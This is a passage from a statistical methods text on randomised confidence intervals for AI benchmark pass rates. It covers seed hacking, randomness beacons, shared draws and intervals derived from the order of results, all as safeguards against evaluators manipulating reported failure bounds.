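It is harder to count how often evaluators withhold item-level results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public repository for evaluation results, stores them only "if available". Item-level results matter because a printed count is only a summary of them. A reader who has the individual passes and fails can recount x, look for clusters of related questions and fit a different model. If a report gives only a percentage rounded to a whole number, the reader may not be able to recover even x. For example, 83% of 510 tests could be anywhere from 421 to 425 passes.

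A Stevens interval printed with x, n, α and u would be easier to recompute than many of the error bars in current use. But nine in ten evaluation reports leave out the temperature, so reports are unlikely to include the random draw, u.

### Why a rerun gives a different count

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a system may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. If this variation is 38% of the binomial variance, as estimated earlier for a fixed benchmark, two runs of the same 100 problems with an average pass rate near 0.5 would differ by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

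Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it because, as the network notes, outputs still depend on details such as how a provider groups requests into batches. Companies that host the same model can also run it with different context lengths or numerical precision, and their versions can differ materially in ability. A rerun through another provider may therefore estimate a different pass rate, and a confidence interval from the first run does not account for that difference.

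Grading adds another source of variation when a language model marks the answers, because marking the same stored answers again can change the count. Anyone recounting x therefore needs the grader's original logged verdicts as well as the outputs.

Outsiders often cannot even try to rerun an evaluation, because developers retire old models and the version still available may not be the one in the report. Reuel and colleagues' records include a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but it was empty in every record.

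Evaluators who keep test sets private deliberately make their results harder to reproduce. Once they publish questions, developers may train on them, perhaps unintentionally, and the test stops measuring performance on unfamiliar material. ISED thinks only withholding a large proportion of the test set can substantially reduce this risk. NIST has started a programme that tests submitted models on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The results should be harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue for openness because private methods, code and data leave others less to scrutinise or build on, but evaluators cannot be fully open and also keep their questions from developers.

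When two parties report the same thing, their scores often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found that 94 of 181 groups of comparable scores from several organisations diverged by more than their 5% threshold. They apply one threshold to every benchmark and ignore sampling variation, so some of these divergences are due to chance. If a system has a 0.8 probability of passing each question on a 100-question benchmark, its scores on two identical runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Differences in prompts and settings probably explain much of the rest, but too many settings are unreported to tell how much.

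### Whether one more random element is harmless

If evaluations already vary this much, one more random number may seem to make no difference. For middling pass rates, that is true of the size of the effect. Adding a uniform draw to the count raises its variance from np(1 − p) to

$$np(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

With 100 tests and a pass rate of 0.5, this is an increase of 0.3%. An endpoint would differ between two independent draws by about a third of a percentage point on average, which is a tenth of the typical difference between two runs in the example above.

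For rare failures, the draw can be the main source of disagreement. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, the draw increases the variance of the count from 100 tests by 83%. Two evaluators who each run 100 tests will both see no failures 82% of the time. They then have identical evidence, but either could report any upper bound from zero to 2.95%, and any difference between their bounds comes entirely from their draws.

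The comparison with other noise also ignores that a second run of the evaluation gives the reader information about the system, while a second draw of u does not. If the second run gives 79 passes instead of 83, the reader can combine the runs for a better estimate of the pass rate. The confidence interval exists to describe that kind of variation. It also covers the random choice of outputs, provided the evaluator samples the tests independently and makes one attempt at each. Drawing u again, however many times, would not improve the estimate.

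An evaluator who dislikes a result can cheat with any interval by rerunning the tests and reporting the better run. But rerunning the tests takes time and money and normally leaves logs and a bill, whereas redrawing the random number for a Stevens interval takes a fraction of a second and need not leave any trace. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which helps a reader judge how tempted an evaluator was to cheat, but not whether they did.

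This matters most when a printed bound informs a decision. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations as informing whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to release with it. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1%, a system with no failures in 100 tests meets it on about one draw in seven. A reader who sees such a bound cannot tell from the report whether it came from the evaluator's first draw or a later one.

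Because evaluations are difficult to rerun, the arithmetic in a report may be the only part an outsider can check. This makes the arithmetic more important, so the difficulty of rerunning is a poor argument for the draw. Reuel and colleagues found only one reporting party for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their collection, so readers usually have no second result for comparison. They can still confirm that the endpoints of a fixed interval follow from the count, but checking a Stevens interval also requires the randomly drawn number, which they have to take on trust.

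If a report prints x and n, a reader who distrusts the draw can ignore it and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the Stevens interval for every possible u. If the evaluator's conclusion also holds for this wider interval, it doesn't depend on the draw. Otherwise, the reader needs some assurance about where u came from. A preregistered plan, fixed before the data are collected, would be a natural place to provide it, and the network already considers preregistration best practice. But no benchmark record in the collection of Reuel and colleagues had a link to such a plan.

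## Publishing a seed, and preventing its choice after the fact

Evaluators usually make random numbers reproducible by publishing a seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator. Anyone who runs the same generator from that seed gets the same u and can recompute the Stevens interval. But the seed doesn't show how many other seeds the evaluator tried first. Ramdas and Manole warn that a dishonest analyst could redraw until the interval looks good, then report the seed for "reproducibility".

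### What a published seed settles

A seed identifies u only if the report also names the generator. Seed 42 gives a first draw of 0.774 in NumPy's current generator, 0.375 in its older one and 0.639 in Python's standard library. With no failures in 100 tests, these draws would give 95% upper bounds on the failure rate of 2.70%, 1.99% and 2.52%.

A reader who has u in full doesn't need the seed to recompute the interval. The seed is published as evidence that nobody picked u by hand, but it is weak evidence. Seed 1 in Python's standard library gives u = 0.134, which puts the bound at 0.98%. A developer who must show a failure rate below 1% would pass with this seed, and few readers would find it suspicious.

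### How a search inflates the error rate

After no failures in 100 tests, the one-sided 95% bound is 1 − (0.05/u)^(1/100). It is below 1% when

$$\frac{0.05}{u} > 0.99^{100} = 0.366, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad u < \frac{0.05}{0.366} = 0.137$$

An honest evaluator who draws once gets a bound below 1% with probability 13.7%. Trying ten seeds and reporting the lowest bound raises that probability to 77%, because all ten draws are above 0.137 with probability 0.863¹⁰ = 0.230.

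Now suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so any bound below 1% is false. As shown earlier, the bound can be false only if no test fails, which has a probability of 0.366. The chance of a false bound is therefore 0.366 × 0.137 = 5.0% with one draw, as the method is designed to ensure, and 0.366 × 0.770 = 28.2% with the best of ten draws.

| Seeds tried | Chance of a bound below 1% after no failures | Chance of a false bound if the true rate is 1% |
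|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 28.2% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 34.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36.6% |

The last figure is simply the chance of seeing no failures. More generally, write q for the chance that a system with true failure rate p passes all 100 tests. For any p up to 2.95%, an evaluator who reports the best of k seeds prints a false bound with probability

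$$q\left[1-\left(1-\frac{0.05}{q}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad q=(1-p)^{100}$$

Searching over seeds can distort the result more when failures are rarer. At a true rate of one in a thousand, ten seeds raise the chance of a false bound to 39%, and unlimited seeds raise it to 90%. Most of these false bounds are zero, because when no failures are observed, the best of ten seeds gives a bound of zero 40% of the time.

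Searching for a favourable seed does much less harm when the pass rate is moderate. With 100 tests and a true pass rate near 0.5, the lower endpoint of a two-sided 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of being above the true rate, and trying unlimited seeds raises that chance to at most about 4%. With 83 passes, a search could raise the lower endpoint by at most 1.1 percentage points, the gap between its lowest and highest possible values.

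### Seed choice in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already know this problem from training, where the seed affects a model's starting values and the order of its data. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods for training language models on their own answers. On the same 175 problems, a method based on majority votes gained 20 problems and lost 11 with one seed, but gained 19 and lost 29 with another. An author who reported only the first run would have shown a net gain of 9 problems and left out the net loss of 10 in the second.

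*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing seeds that make a method look better than it is. It simulates the practice by taking ten of 500 training runs at random and keeping the best three, but does not accuse anyone of doing this. The guarantee of differential privacy depends on random noise, so even someone who only wants the most accurate model must not choose the seed by its result. The exact coverage of a Stevens interval depends on the random draw in the same way.

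The usual advice about seeds in training does not help with a Stevens interval. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that giving every method the same seed does not remove the effect of luck, and recommends training with several seeds and reporting the range. The range is informative because nobody can predict how a new seed will affect training, whereas a second draw for a Stevens interval adds no information. Searching for a favourable seed also takes far less computation for a Stevens interval than for training, where each new seed requires another run.

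### A plan, a convention or a hash

Naming the seed in a preregistered plan prevents an evaluator from substituting another one later, but not from searching for a favourable one before registration. A lower draw gives a lower upper bound whatever the count, so the evaluator can recognise a favourable seed before running any tests. Searching before registration gives the same chance of a false bound as searching afterwards. The plan therefore needs to specify how u will be derived from something that nobody can yet predict.

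A convention for all reports would stop individual evaluators from choosing the seed. But if it prescribed one seed and one generator, every report would use the same u, and coverage would oscillate as it does for any fixed rule. Evaluators who want a fixed u may as well set it to 1/2 and print the mid-p interval.

The seed can instead vary with the dataset's name. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), from a particle-physics group, recommends this for bootstrap calculations, to avoid the question of whether someone chose the seed "to give a specific outcome". The group computes each seed from the name with a hash function, which turns any text or file into a number that looks random and changes completely if one character changes.

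The rule works for the group because the choice of random numbers has a negligible effect on its results. The effect on a Stevens interval can be large, and an evaluator can get a new draw by adding a version number to the name. Even an evaluator who does not control the names can compute u for every benchmark in advance and then choose which benchmarks to report.

Anyone who adopts such a rule should use a standard hash function such as SHA-256. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) reports that its earlier drafts used Python's built-in hash(), which by default gives the same text a different value each time Python starts. As a result, none of the simulated numbers in those drafts could be reproduced, and two tables of the same quantity disagreed.

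Hashing the results file ties u to the evaluation, but the evaluator can still get a new draw without changing the results by adding a space or reordering the columns. On average, it takes about seven versions of the file to get u below 0.137.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) analyses the same attack by the owner of a private benchmark. The owner publishes hashes of all the items, and a random number that depends on those hashes determines which items to reveal for inspection. If ten of 1,000 items are flawed and the owner reveals 100, the sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the owner prepares five versions, for example by reordering the items or adding a dummy one, the chance of finding a version whose sample misses all ten rises to 88%.

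A file format containing only the passes and fails in a prescribed order would rule out trivial edits. But every evaluation with no failures in 100 tests would then have the same file and the same u, so the draw would stop being random in the case where randomness matters most.

### Registries that issue draws

Kabaila suggests a website run by a reputable organisation. A user would enter a name and a project title and receive a value of u from a physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise, along with an identification number. The report would include both, and the site would permanently list every user, project, identification number and value of u.

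A reader could see from the list whether a user had asked twice for the same project. It would be much harder to spot a second request made by a colleague under a different title. An evaluator could also explain an unused draw by saying the project was cancelled, and sometimes that would be true.

Karamuk and colleagues deal with both problems by making the name binding. The person who will rely on the result fixes the name of the audit and a set of independent servers in advance. Each server accepts only one registration under that name. After the draw, the person asks the servers directly what they registered, and if the owner does not complete the audit the servers list, the audit fails. One honest server among those required is enough to prevent a second draw. However, a genuine technical failure at one server also fails the audit. The rule also does not protect a reader who accepts whatever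 name the evaluator supplies, as readers of published reports normally do.

Ramdas and Manole propose a central repository from which an analyst requests a fixed number of uniform random numbers and must use all of them. This stops the analyst from discarding bad draws, provided someone checks, but the analyst must also assign each number to an interval before seeing the results. Otherwise, an evaluator who requests 20 numbers for 20 intervals can give the lowest one to the headline result, and that number is below 0.137 with probability 95%.

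They also suggest publishing every random number used in an analysis and testing whether the whole set looks uniform. They concede that a determined analyst could get round this too. The analyst could, for example, reassign the numbers, which would leave the set unchanged and so could not affect a test of uniformity.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a fresh random number at regular times and keeps the old ones available. If an evaluator commits to using the number from a stated future time as the seed, they cannot search for a favourable one, because the number does not exist yet.

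NIST runs a randomness beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a time stamp, a digital signature and a hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old value without detection. The beacon's web page still calls it a prototype and a beta version. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists uses such as choosing the test and control groups in a clinical trial and assigning court cases to judges.

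Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a NIST draft, explain how to use a beacon so that others can check the result later. Applied to a Stevens interval, the procedure is:

1. Publish a statement that names the beacon, the exact time of the value, the program that will turn it into u, and what to do if the beacon produces no value at that time.
2. When the value appears, hash it together with the hash of the statement to get the seed.
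3. Run the program and report the result, whatever it is.

The exact time matters because NIST's beacon publishes 1,440 values a day, and an evaluator who could pick the minute afterwards could use any of them as the seed. When nobody has published a statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend the value at noon UTC, preferably on the first day of a month, and an explanation for any other choice. This leaves fewer values to choose from, but an evaluator could still wait for a month with a favourable one.

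The chosen time should also come after the results are final. If u appears before testing starts, an evaluator with an unlucky draw can easily cancel the evaluation and register another. To avoid this, a plan could take the noon value on the day after the evaluator publishes a hash of the graded results. The hash proves only that the file existed before the draw. Editing the file beforehand gains nothing because the evaluator can't predict the draw, as they could if it were computed from the file alone. An evaluator could still publish several versions and keep the best, so readers need to be able to see every version.

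Users of NIST's beacon have to trust NIST, an objection made in the documentation of drand, a rival beacon. This would matter especially for NIST's own evaluations of AI models. Independent organisations run drand jointly as the League of Entropy, whose supporters include Cloudflare and the University of Chile. Each server, or node, holds part of a secret key, and the random number comes from a signature that the nodes can only produce together. According to *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023), the operators of at least 12 of the 22 nodes would have had to collude to learn a number early. Even then, they could not have changed it, because the key and the round number determine every future value.

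The newer drand network publishes a number every three seconds, so a plan has to specify the round. It should also name the network, because these services change. Romailler reported plans to close another drand network about a year after its launch because its signatures did not follow the relevant standard. A report can print the round's signature so that, even if the network closes, readers can check the signature against the public key without contacting drand.

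*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) used the drand beacon to set the seeds for its test of a published model that predicts the effects of actions. The researchers fixed their protocol and code, registered both on the Open Science Framework, and took the first drand value after registration. They hashed that value with the hash of the protocol to get a master value, and derived every seed from it.

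"The first value after registration" needs a precise definition when several servers record the registration. Karamuk and colleagues found that when one submission reached three servers up to a second apart, the servers selected different drand rounds in about a third of trials, which would give an evaluator two draws to choose from. To prevent this, their protocol has the person registering sign the number of the current round, and every server either uses the random value published two rounds later or rejects the submission. In 630 trials, all servers that accepted the same submission used the same round.

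A beacon is the best of these remedies for a single interval, because the evaluator cannot predict or influence u. The reader still has to know that the evaluator registered only one plan. The extra work is also considerable for an interval about 12% shorter than Clopper–Pearson at ten tests, and the reduction is smaller with more tests.

### A draw by an outside evaluator

A developer could ask an outside evaluator to draw u, which requires no special infrastructure. But the reader must then trust the evaluator, who may depend on the developer for money or access to models. McClurg (2023), in *A guide on how to use drand properly*, calls a single third party a "weak link" because someone could pressure it. Hiding the results from the evaluator would not help much, since a low draw favours the developer whatever the count.

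The developer and the outsider can remove most of this risk by drawing u together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 and publishes a hash of the number and some random text, which stops others from guessing the number. Both then reveal their numbers, and u is the fractional part of the sum. If either party chose at random and kept the number secret, u is uniform. Kelsey and colleagues combine two beacons on the same principle, so one honest beacon is enough. The party that reveals second can still work out u and then refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed evaluation.

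### Limiting what a search can gain

Truncation replaces any draw of u below 1/2 with 1/2 in a one-sided upper bound. This limits the damage an evaluator can do by searching for a favourable seed, but it doesn't control where u comes from. Coverage remains at least 95% if the evaluator draws u honestly, and an evaluator who searches can't use a value below 1/2.

To see how much a search can still do, suppose the evaluator always manages to use 1/2. The bound is then below the true rate p only if the observed count x satisfies

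$$P(X < x \mid p) + \tfrac12 P(X = x \mid p) < 0.05$$

Doubling both sides gives 2P(X < x) + P(X = x) < 0.10, and the left side is at least P(X ≤ x). A false bound therefore requires a count so low that the chance of that count or a lower one is under 10%. Such counts have a total probability of less than 10%, so even an unlimited search cannot raise the error rate from 5% to 10%, whatever the number of tests or the true rate.

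For no failures in 100 tests, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average bound with one honest draw | Lowest bound a search can find | Error rate with an unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | 2.02% | 0 | Up to nearly 100%, for very rare failures |
| Stevens, truncated at 1/2 | 2.46% | 2.28% | Under 10% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.95% | 2.95% | At most 5% |

Truncation keeps about half of the average gain over Clopper–Pearson and makes it impossible to claim a failure rate below 1% from 100 tests. However, it loses exact coverage, so an evaluator who wanted the draw only for that no longer has a reason to use it. With 100 tests, the truncated bound has exactly 95% coverage for true failure rates between 2.28% and 2.95%, but 100% coverage for all lower rates.

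For a lower bound on a pass rate, the evaluator uses the smaller of u and 1/2 instead. A two-sided interval needs both rules, one for each endpoint, and then always contains the mid-p interval. An evaluator searching for a favourable seed can therefore do no better than the mid-p interval, which they could have reported openly without a draw.

### Reports with many intervals

A report on many systems or categories needs a separate draw for each interval. Using one draw for all leaves the coverage of each interval at 95%, but makes the intervals more likely to miss their true values together.

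Suppose a report gives upper bounds for 20 systems, each with 100 tests and a true failure rate of 1%. A bound is false if its system has no failures and u is below 0.137. With a shared draw, u is below 0.137 for all of the systems or for none:

| | One shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no false bounds | 86% | 36% |
| Chance of five or more false bounds | 12% | 0.3% |

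Readers of a report with twenty 95% bounds expect about one to be wrong. Separate draws keep the number close to one, while a shared draw usually gives none and occasionally seven or eight. *Stable Distillation and High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (Christ, Hall and Steinsaltz, 2022) recommends using different seeds for different tests for the same reason. Its method adds random noise to data and can be used, for example, to screen thousands of genes.

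The evaluator does not need a separate beacon value for each interval. One value is enough if the program hashes it with a different label each time:

```python
import hashlib

def draw(statement_hash, beacon_value, label):
    text = f"{statement_hash}|{beacon_value}|{label}"
    digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).digest()
    return (int.from_bytes(digest[:6], "big") + 0.5) / 2**48
```

The published statement should list the labels, because an evaluator who can rename an interval can redraw it.

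Labels are also safer than seeds from a home-made formula. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) reports that an audit of its seeds found accidental reuse. One formula added seven times an index to the repetition number, so raising the index by one and lowering the repetition number by seven gave the same seed.

An evaluator who can choose the master seed can still search for favourable draws, even if every draw is derived from that one seed. If three headline bounds each come from 100 tests with no failures, the evaluator would have to try about 390 master seeds on average to bring all three below 1%. For ten such bounds it would take about 440 million, which is still feasible on an ordinary computer.

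Separate draws can mislead readers who compare systems. If two systems each have no failures in 100 tests, separate draws give them different bounds, and a table sorted by bound would rank them by luck. A shared draw gives them the same bound. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* uses shared random numbers in its comparisons to remove irrelevant noise, and warns that the results are then not independent.

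When an evaluator compares two systems, the dependence created by using the same draw for both bounds need not matter. In the comparison of robot systems by Vincent and colleagues, each of the two bounds has an error rate of 2.5%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, however the bounds depend on each other. The evaluator can therefore safely use the same draw for both.

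## Taking the random number from the order of the results

A public beacon prevents an evaluator from choosing u, but it needs a plan published in advance and readers who will check it. The evaluation also has its own source of chance, the order in which the passes and fails occur. Suppose a system passes two of five tests. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its record might be 01001 or 10010. The count is the same, but a fixed rule can turn the two orders into different values of u. Analysts who apply the same rule to the same record will get the same interval without needing a seed.

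### Why the order behaves like a random draw

If the tests are independent and share the same pass rate p, any particular record with x passes has probability p^x(1 − p)^(n−x), wherever the passes fall. Dividing by the probability of getting x passes in any order gives

$$P(\text{record} \mid X = x) = \frac{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}{\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{x}}$$

Once the count of passes is known, the pass rate p cancels out and all possible orderings are equally likely. If an analyst ranks the M possible orderings from 1 to M by a fixed rule, dividing the observed ordering's rank by M gives a number close to a uniform draw.

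Ramdas and Manole suggest a simpler version for continuous measurements, such as the time a system takes on each task. They use the rank of the last measurement among all n, which is independent of the average. This doesn't work for pass/fail results. The last result then has only two possible values, so the analyst needs the whole record.

### Korn's interval and Thulin's algorithm

Korn (1987) introduced the first interval of this kind in *Data-randomized confidence intervals for discrete distributions*. The draw, u, is the one-sided p-value from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which adds up the positions of the passes in the record. This p-value is the share of orderings whose sum is no higher than the observed one, so passes near the beginning give a low u.

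Thulin describes a more general algorithm that works with any ranking of the orderings. His example reads each record as a binary number and sorts the records by size. For two passes in five tests, the ten orderings are, from smallest to largest:

00011, 00101, 00110, 01001, 01010, 01100, 10001, 10010, 10100, 11000

The record 01001 is fourth, so u = 0.4. The same results read backwards are 10010, which is eighth, so u = 0.8. (Thulin's formulas use the opposite convention, so his 0.4 is 0.6 here.)

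Because the ranks move in steps, using the same u for both endpoints does not quite guarantee 95% coverage. Korn did not say how to find the lower endpoint. Kabaila's rule uses k/M for the upper endpoint, where k is the rank, and (k − 1)/M for the lower. This interval contains the Stevens interval for every draw between those two values. Choosing a rank at random and then a random point within its step would give an ordinary uniform draw, so coverage is at least 95%.

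| Record | u for the lower endpoint | u for the upper endpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00011 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.053 to 0.748 |
| 01001 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.063 to 0.806 |
| 10010 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.091 to 0.842 |
| 11000 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.122 to 0.853 |
| Clopper–Pearson, any order | 0 | 1 | 0.053 to 0.853 |

Korn's rule reverses the two middle records. The passes in 01001 are in positions 2 and 5, which add up to 7. Eight of the ten orderings have a sum of 7 or less, so u = 0.8. For 10010 the sum is 5 and u = 0.4.

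Different orderings can share the same Korn p-value because rank sums can tie, although Kabaila describes the p-value as different for every ordering. The records 10010 and 01100 both have a sum of 5, and the ten orderings produce only seven different p-values. With ties, subtracting a single step is not enough to get the lower endpoint. The analyst should use the share of orderings with a strictly lower sum, which is 0.2 for 10010, or break the ties by a stated rule. Neither is needed with the binary ranking, which has no ties.

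Thulin's algorithm begins by listing all the orderings, which is impossible for most test sets. Fifty passes in 100 tests can occur in about 10²⁹ orders. But the binary rank can be computed directly, by counting for each pass how many orderings have a fail in that place and match the record up to there:

```python
from math import comb

def draws_from_order(results):      # 1s and 0s in the agreed order
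    n, left = len(results), sum(results)
    total, smaller = comb(n, left), 0
    for i, r in enumerate(results):
        if r:
            smaller += comb(n - 1 - i, left)
            left -= 1
    return smaller / total, (smaller + 1) / total
```

The first number is u for the lower endpoint and the second is u for the upper one.

### Coverage with 20 tests

With 20 tests there are 21 possible counts but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records. Thulin found that an interval based on all of these records has near-perfect coverage for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Like the Stevens interval, it is slightly wider than the Wilson interval in that range, but the difference soon shrinks as n grows. Because of ties, the plain rank-sum version has only 1,351 distinct values, still far more than 21.

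The improvement is smaller outside that range, because extreme counts have few orderings. In 20 tests, one pass has 20 possible orderings and no passes has only one. At a true rate of 0.05, the coverage is 0.975, compared with 0.984 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.950 for Stevens. The upper endpoint is never below 0.168, its value for no passes, so any interval that misses this true rate must lie entirely above it.

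### The split-sample method

A different way to use the order comes from Decrouez and Hall (2014), in *Split sample methods for constructing confidence intervals for binomial and Poisson parameters*. The evaluator divides the record into a first part of n₁ tests and a second part of n₂, and averages the two pass rates:

$$\tilde p = \frac12\left(\frac{x_1}{n_1}+\frac{x_2}{n_2}\right), \qquad n_1 \approx \frac n2 + 0.15\,n^{3/4}$$

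where x₁ and x₂ are the passes in each part. This average then replaces x/n in an existing formula such as Wilson's. With 20 tests the parts have 11 and 9 tests, and the average has 119 possible values instead of 21. Decrouez and Hall report that the method removes most of the oscillation and usually makes the interval slightly narrower.

The parts must be unequal, because with two halves of ten tests each, the average is just x/20 again. *Normal approximation and smoothness for sums of means of lattice-valued random variables* (Decrouez and Hall, 2013) gives the theory, which grew out of a quarantine inspection problem that involved a sum of two contamination rates. The paper shows that the error from discreteness becomes smaller than the error from skewness if the ratio n₁/n₂ tends to an irrational number, or tends to a simple fraction slowly enough. Under the formula above, the ratio is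 about 1 + 0.6/n^(1/4), which approaches 1 slowly enough.

Thulin argues that the split amounts to adding coarse random noise to the count, and that finer noise works better. Adding the rank-based u, minus one half, to the count before applying Wilson's formula gives smaller oscillations than the split and an interval that is no wider. In his comparison at n = 20, the Korn interval also had better coverage than the split-sample interval.

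In big samples, the split also moves the endpoints more than the Stevens random number does. With two passes in ten tests, the upper endpoint of the split-sample Wilson interval ranges from 0.476 to 0.558, depending on where the passes fall, which is a smaller range than for the Stevens interval. But with 40 passes in 200 tests, Thulin gives a range of 0.016, about three times the Stevens figure of 0.005. The most lopsided splits, which hardly ever happen, would widen the range to 0.035.

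Kabaila adds that the split can give a lower estimate to a system with more passes. With 20 tests, nine passes that all fall in the second part give an estimate of 0.50, while ten passes that all fall in the first part give 0.45. This cannot happen with Korn's or Thulin's method, where u only separates records with the same count, so ranking whole records is preferable.

### Is the ranking arbitrary?

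Kabaila takes two objections to data-randomised intervals from Stephen Senn, who was originally criticising a way of improving tests for trends. These tests score ordered categories, such as "worse", "unchanged" and "better", and fractional scores can separate results that whole-number scores would tie. Senn (2007), in *Drawbacks to noninteger scoring for ordered categorical data*, concluded that tests with fractional scores are usually inferior despite their greater power. According to Kabaila, Senn's reason is that a method should separate tied results only if they can be meaningfully compared.

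No such comparison exists for pass/fail records. Both 01001 and 10010 have probability p²(1 − p)³, so neither is better evidence of a high pass rate, yet under the binary rule the endpoints for 10010 are about 0.03 and 0.04 higher. Order could matter only if the pass rate changed during testing, and then the binomial model would be wrong. A defender can fairly reply that the ranking is there to improve coverage and need not mean anything, but defenders of an outside draw give the same reply. Taking u from the data removes the disagreement between analysts but does not make u any more relevant to the system.

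Senn also objects that many rankings are equally good, so analysts would get the same answer only if they all agreed on one. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten orderings. Even with the binary rule, an analyst can read the record forwards or backwards and sort from the smallest or the largest, which gives u = 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8 for the record 01001. Kabaila thinks a general convention is unrealistic. A single evaluation report doesn't need one, because its plan can name the rule, or even include the program, before testing begins. This stops the evaluator from choosing a rule afterwards, but two laboratories with different rules can still print different intervals for identical records.

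Kabaila and Thulin both raise a third problem, which a convention would also leave unsolved. If the tests are independent and identical, shuffling the record does not change the evidence about p, so it should not change the interval. Every ordinary interval has this property, called invariance, but every data-randomised interval lacks it. Thulin concludes that in most binomial experiments it is neither reasonable nor desirable for the order of the observations to affect the inference.

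### Item order in AI test sets

These objections are stronger for AI benchmarks than for many laboratory experiments, because benchmark questions often have no natural order. A robot's trials happen one after another at recorded times, whereas the order of questions in a benchmark file may reflect only how someone compiled it.

A reader also needs the individual results to compute the rank. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that evaluators rarely share them and argues that they should by default. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each response has an identifier that begins with the identifier of its question, so a rule could sort the results by identifier. For a data-randomised interval, the evaluator could publish only a row of ones and zeros and keep the questions private, but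 readers could not then check how the evaluator had chosen the order.

Without a record of the order of the results, software has to generate one at random. *split-sample*, an R function for the method of Decrouez and Hall, takes only the number of successes and the number of trials. Its documentation warns that its output depends on the state of the random number generator, the problem that using the recorded order was meant to solve.

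Evaluation tools make the order easy to change. *Options*, a settings page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool Inspect, lists a command for shuffling the questions, and the institute's function reference shows that the setting accepts an integer as well as true or false. Inspect also runs several questions in parallel, so if an analyst used the order in which answers finished, slow questions would come late, and these may well be the hard ones.

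Sorting by difficulty breaks the assumption that all orderings are equally likely. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 questions at random, lists them from easiest to hardest, and tests a system that passes every question below a certain difficulty and fails the rest. The number of passes is still binomial, but every record has all its passes first, so its rank is always the highest and u is always about 1. At a true pass rate of 0.5, the lower endpoint is above the true rate in 5.8% of evaluations instead of 2.5%, and total coverage falls to 92.2%. Grouping questions by topic causes a similar problem if the system is better at the topics that come first.

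The interval can miss more often when the evaluator wants the average pass rate on a fixed set of questions. Suppose a system always passes 19 of 20 questions and fails the other one 19% of the time, so its average pass rate is 99.05%. If the unreliable question comes first, any record with a failure is 0 followed by nineteen 1s, the smallest of its 20 orderings. The upper endpoint is then 99.00%, just below the true average. The 95% interval therefore misses in 19% of evaluations, solely because of that question's position in the list.

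The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval does not have this weakness. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) proves that it still covers the average pass probability at its stated level when the tests have different pass probabilities, provided that level is at least 50%. The paper also shows that some other two-sided intervals lack this protection, as do one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds.

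Shuffling the questions at random makes their results exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Ramdas and Manole note that a random permutation does this for any set of variables. But the shuffle needs a random number from outside the data, and the evaluator must show that nobody chose it, so it is simpler to use that number as u.

An evaluator who can rearrange the questions after seeing the results can search for an order that gives a favourable bound, just as others search for a favourable seed. With one failure in 100 tests, the position of that failure determines u. If failures are marked 1 and passes 0, and the possible sequences are ranked as binary numbers, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.66% when the failure comes first and 2.98% when it comes last. Fixing the order before testing prevents this search, but an evaluator can still use results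 from earlier models to see which questions are hard and put those at the end.

The method works best when one prompt produces many answers, each sampled with fresh randomness, and the software numbers each answer when it requests it. The binomial model then holds, since all the answers are to the same question and difficulty does not vary. The evaluator still has to keep every answer under its original number.

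### No failures, only one ordering

If a system fails none of its tests, its results have only one possible order. Kabaila's rule then sets u = 0 for the lower endpoint and u = 1 for the upper one, which gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. Thulin's algorithm needs this correction because, as written, it gives the single ordering a value of 1, and the upper endpoint for a count of zero then has no solution.

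In many safety evaluations, the evaluators hope to see no failures, but if there are none, the order of the results cannot supply any randomness. For 100 tests without a failure, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is therefore always 2.95%. This avoids the absurd bounds of zero but also loses the gain over Clopper–Pearson.

Taking the random number from the order of the results also limits how far a dishonest evaluator can raise the interval's error rate. With 100 tests and a true failure rate just above 2.98%, always picking the most favourable order can raise the error rate of the 95% upper bound from 5% to about 20%. An unlimited search over seeds can raise it to nearly 100%.

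## Showing every possible draw, and what to print

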